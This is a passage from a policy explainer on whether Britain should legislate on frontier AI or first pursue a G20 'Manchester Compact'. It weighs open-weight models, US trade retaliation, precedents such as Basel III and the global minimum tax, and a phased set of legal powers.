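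Models with downloadable weights are even harder to control. They come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories, and the main platforms that distribute them, GitHub and Hugging Face, are tied to the United States, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026). British law could require developers with a British business to test such models before publishing them, and could stop British companies from using or hosting dangerous ones. But it could not recall a copy from a criminal's computer, and a Chinese developer with no British business could ignore it. Developers can exclude a region in their licences, as Meta did when it withheld the rights to its Llama 4 models from companies based in the EU, but this will not deter criminals.

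Open models also weaken the threat of lost access, because Britain could run them on its own computers if American companies left. The University of Surrey paper warns against relying on this. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models, and if it asked its allies to do the same, the US government would control both Britain's main supply of models and its fallback.

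### Pressure through trade

The US government can also retaliate against British legislation with trade measures that don't involve AI models. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs, and limits on exports of American chips, against countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American technology companies. A British frontier law would mostly affect American companies because they build most of the models, so the White House could present even neutral rules as an attack on them.

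Britain has a lot to lose from a dispute with the United States. The two countries signed a technology agreement in September 2025 that covered AI, among other things. The United States suspended talks on it that December because it wanted more progress on wider trade disputes. Those disputes included food standards and Britain's tax on digital services, so the suspension is only indirect evidence of how the United States would respond to an AI safety law.

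Governments have not always given way to American pressure. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it, but Britain kept its own when it reached a tariff deal with the US that May. The EU has kept the AI Act's duties on frontier developers despite American complaints.

A British law might provoke less opposition if it resembled American rules. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters in The Straits Times. American officials would struggle to call a similar British duty hostile to their industry, but they could object much more easily if Britain took the power to stop an American company from launching a model.

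### The Manchester Compact

The government's alternative is to seek international agreement first. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
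- **Transparency:** developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- **Public benefit:** developers build AI for purposes such as medicine and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The government hopes for an agreement at the summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham said common principles should come before a dedicated British law, and ministers have set no timetable for such a law.

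An international agreement would deal with much of what a British law could not. If the United States and China applied similar rules, a developer could not escape them by leaving Britain, and inspectors would work in the countries where companies train their models. Companies would also have less to fear from careless rivals. In the exchange that Byrne published, Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which goes well beyond the Seoul commitments.

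But the Compact by itself would be another voluntary commitment, because the G20 has no legislature or court and its joint statements are political promises. The Prime Minister's Office says Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and responsible, and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but it does not mention a treaty or penalties. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had recommended both domestic legislation and an international convention, which could have created legal obligations between states.

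When Byrne questioned Burnham, he said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. A promise to allow independent checks would not settle how much of the results a company could withhold from the public.

Agreement is also far from certain. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead, but needs support from the United States and China. The United States boycotted the G20 summit in South Africa in November 2025. It may be more receptive now, since Trump has spoken of "guardrails" for AI and his task force wants incident reports. But wording that satisfied the United States, China and everyone else could easily be as vague as the Bletchley Declaration.

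### Would a British law help or hinder the Compact?

Non-binding international standards can become strict rules when countries write them into their own laws. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders endorsed the Basel III standards on how much capital banks should hold. The standards had no legal force, but national regulators applied them and could punish a bank that fell short. The Manchester Compact would also need national regulators to enforce it, and Britain could not do this without an Act of Parliament, because no British regulator has the necessary powers over frontier developers.

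The global minimum tax on large companies is a less encouraging example. More than 130 countries agreed on it in 2021, and Britain passed its law in 2023, but the United States never adopted the agreed rules. In June 2025, after Congress had considered a retaliatory tax, Britain and the rest of the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from the main parts of the system. A frontier AI law that exempted American companies would apply to almost no developers.

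Passing a strict law before the summit could therefore hinder the Compact if it persuaded Washington that the project was aimed at American companies. Parliament might also have to amend the Act if the G20 rejected its definitions. But Burnham would find it easier to ask other governments for binding rules if Britain already had some, or had at least published a draft. Negotiators would have specific clauses to discuss, and developers could say which ones were unworkable before anyone had to obey them.

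Waiting also carries risks. If ministers started on a bill only after November 2027 and it moved as quickly as the 2023 bill on self-driving vehicles, it would become law in about May 2028, and regulations would take longer. A general election is due by August 2029, so a slower bill could be lost, as the DPDI Bill was. Business Quarter reported that Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit. AISI had just warned him that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

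Britain can introduce new powers in stages. A duty to report serious incidents would add little cost for companies that already report them to the EU or California, and it would fit the Compact's second principle. A power to block releases carries a greater risk of losing access to models and of a dispute with Washington, so ministers have a stronger case for seeking American agreement before using it.
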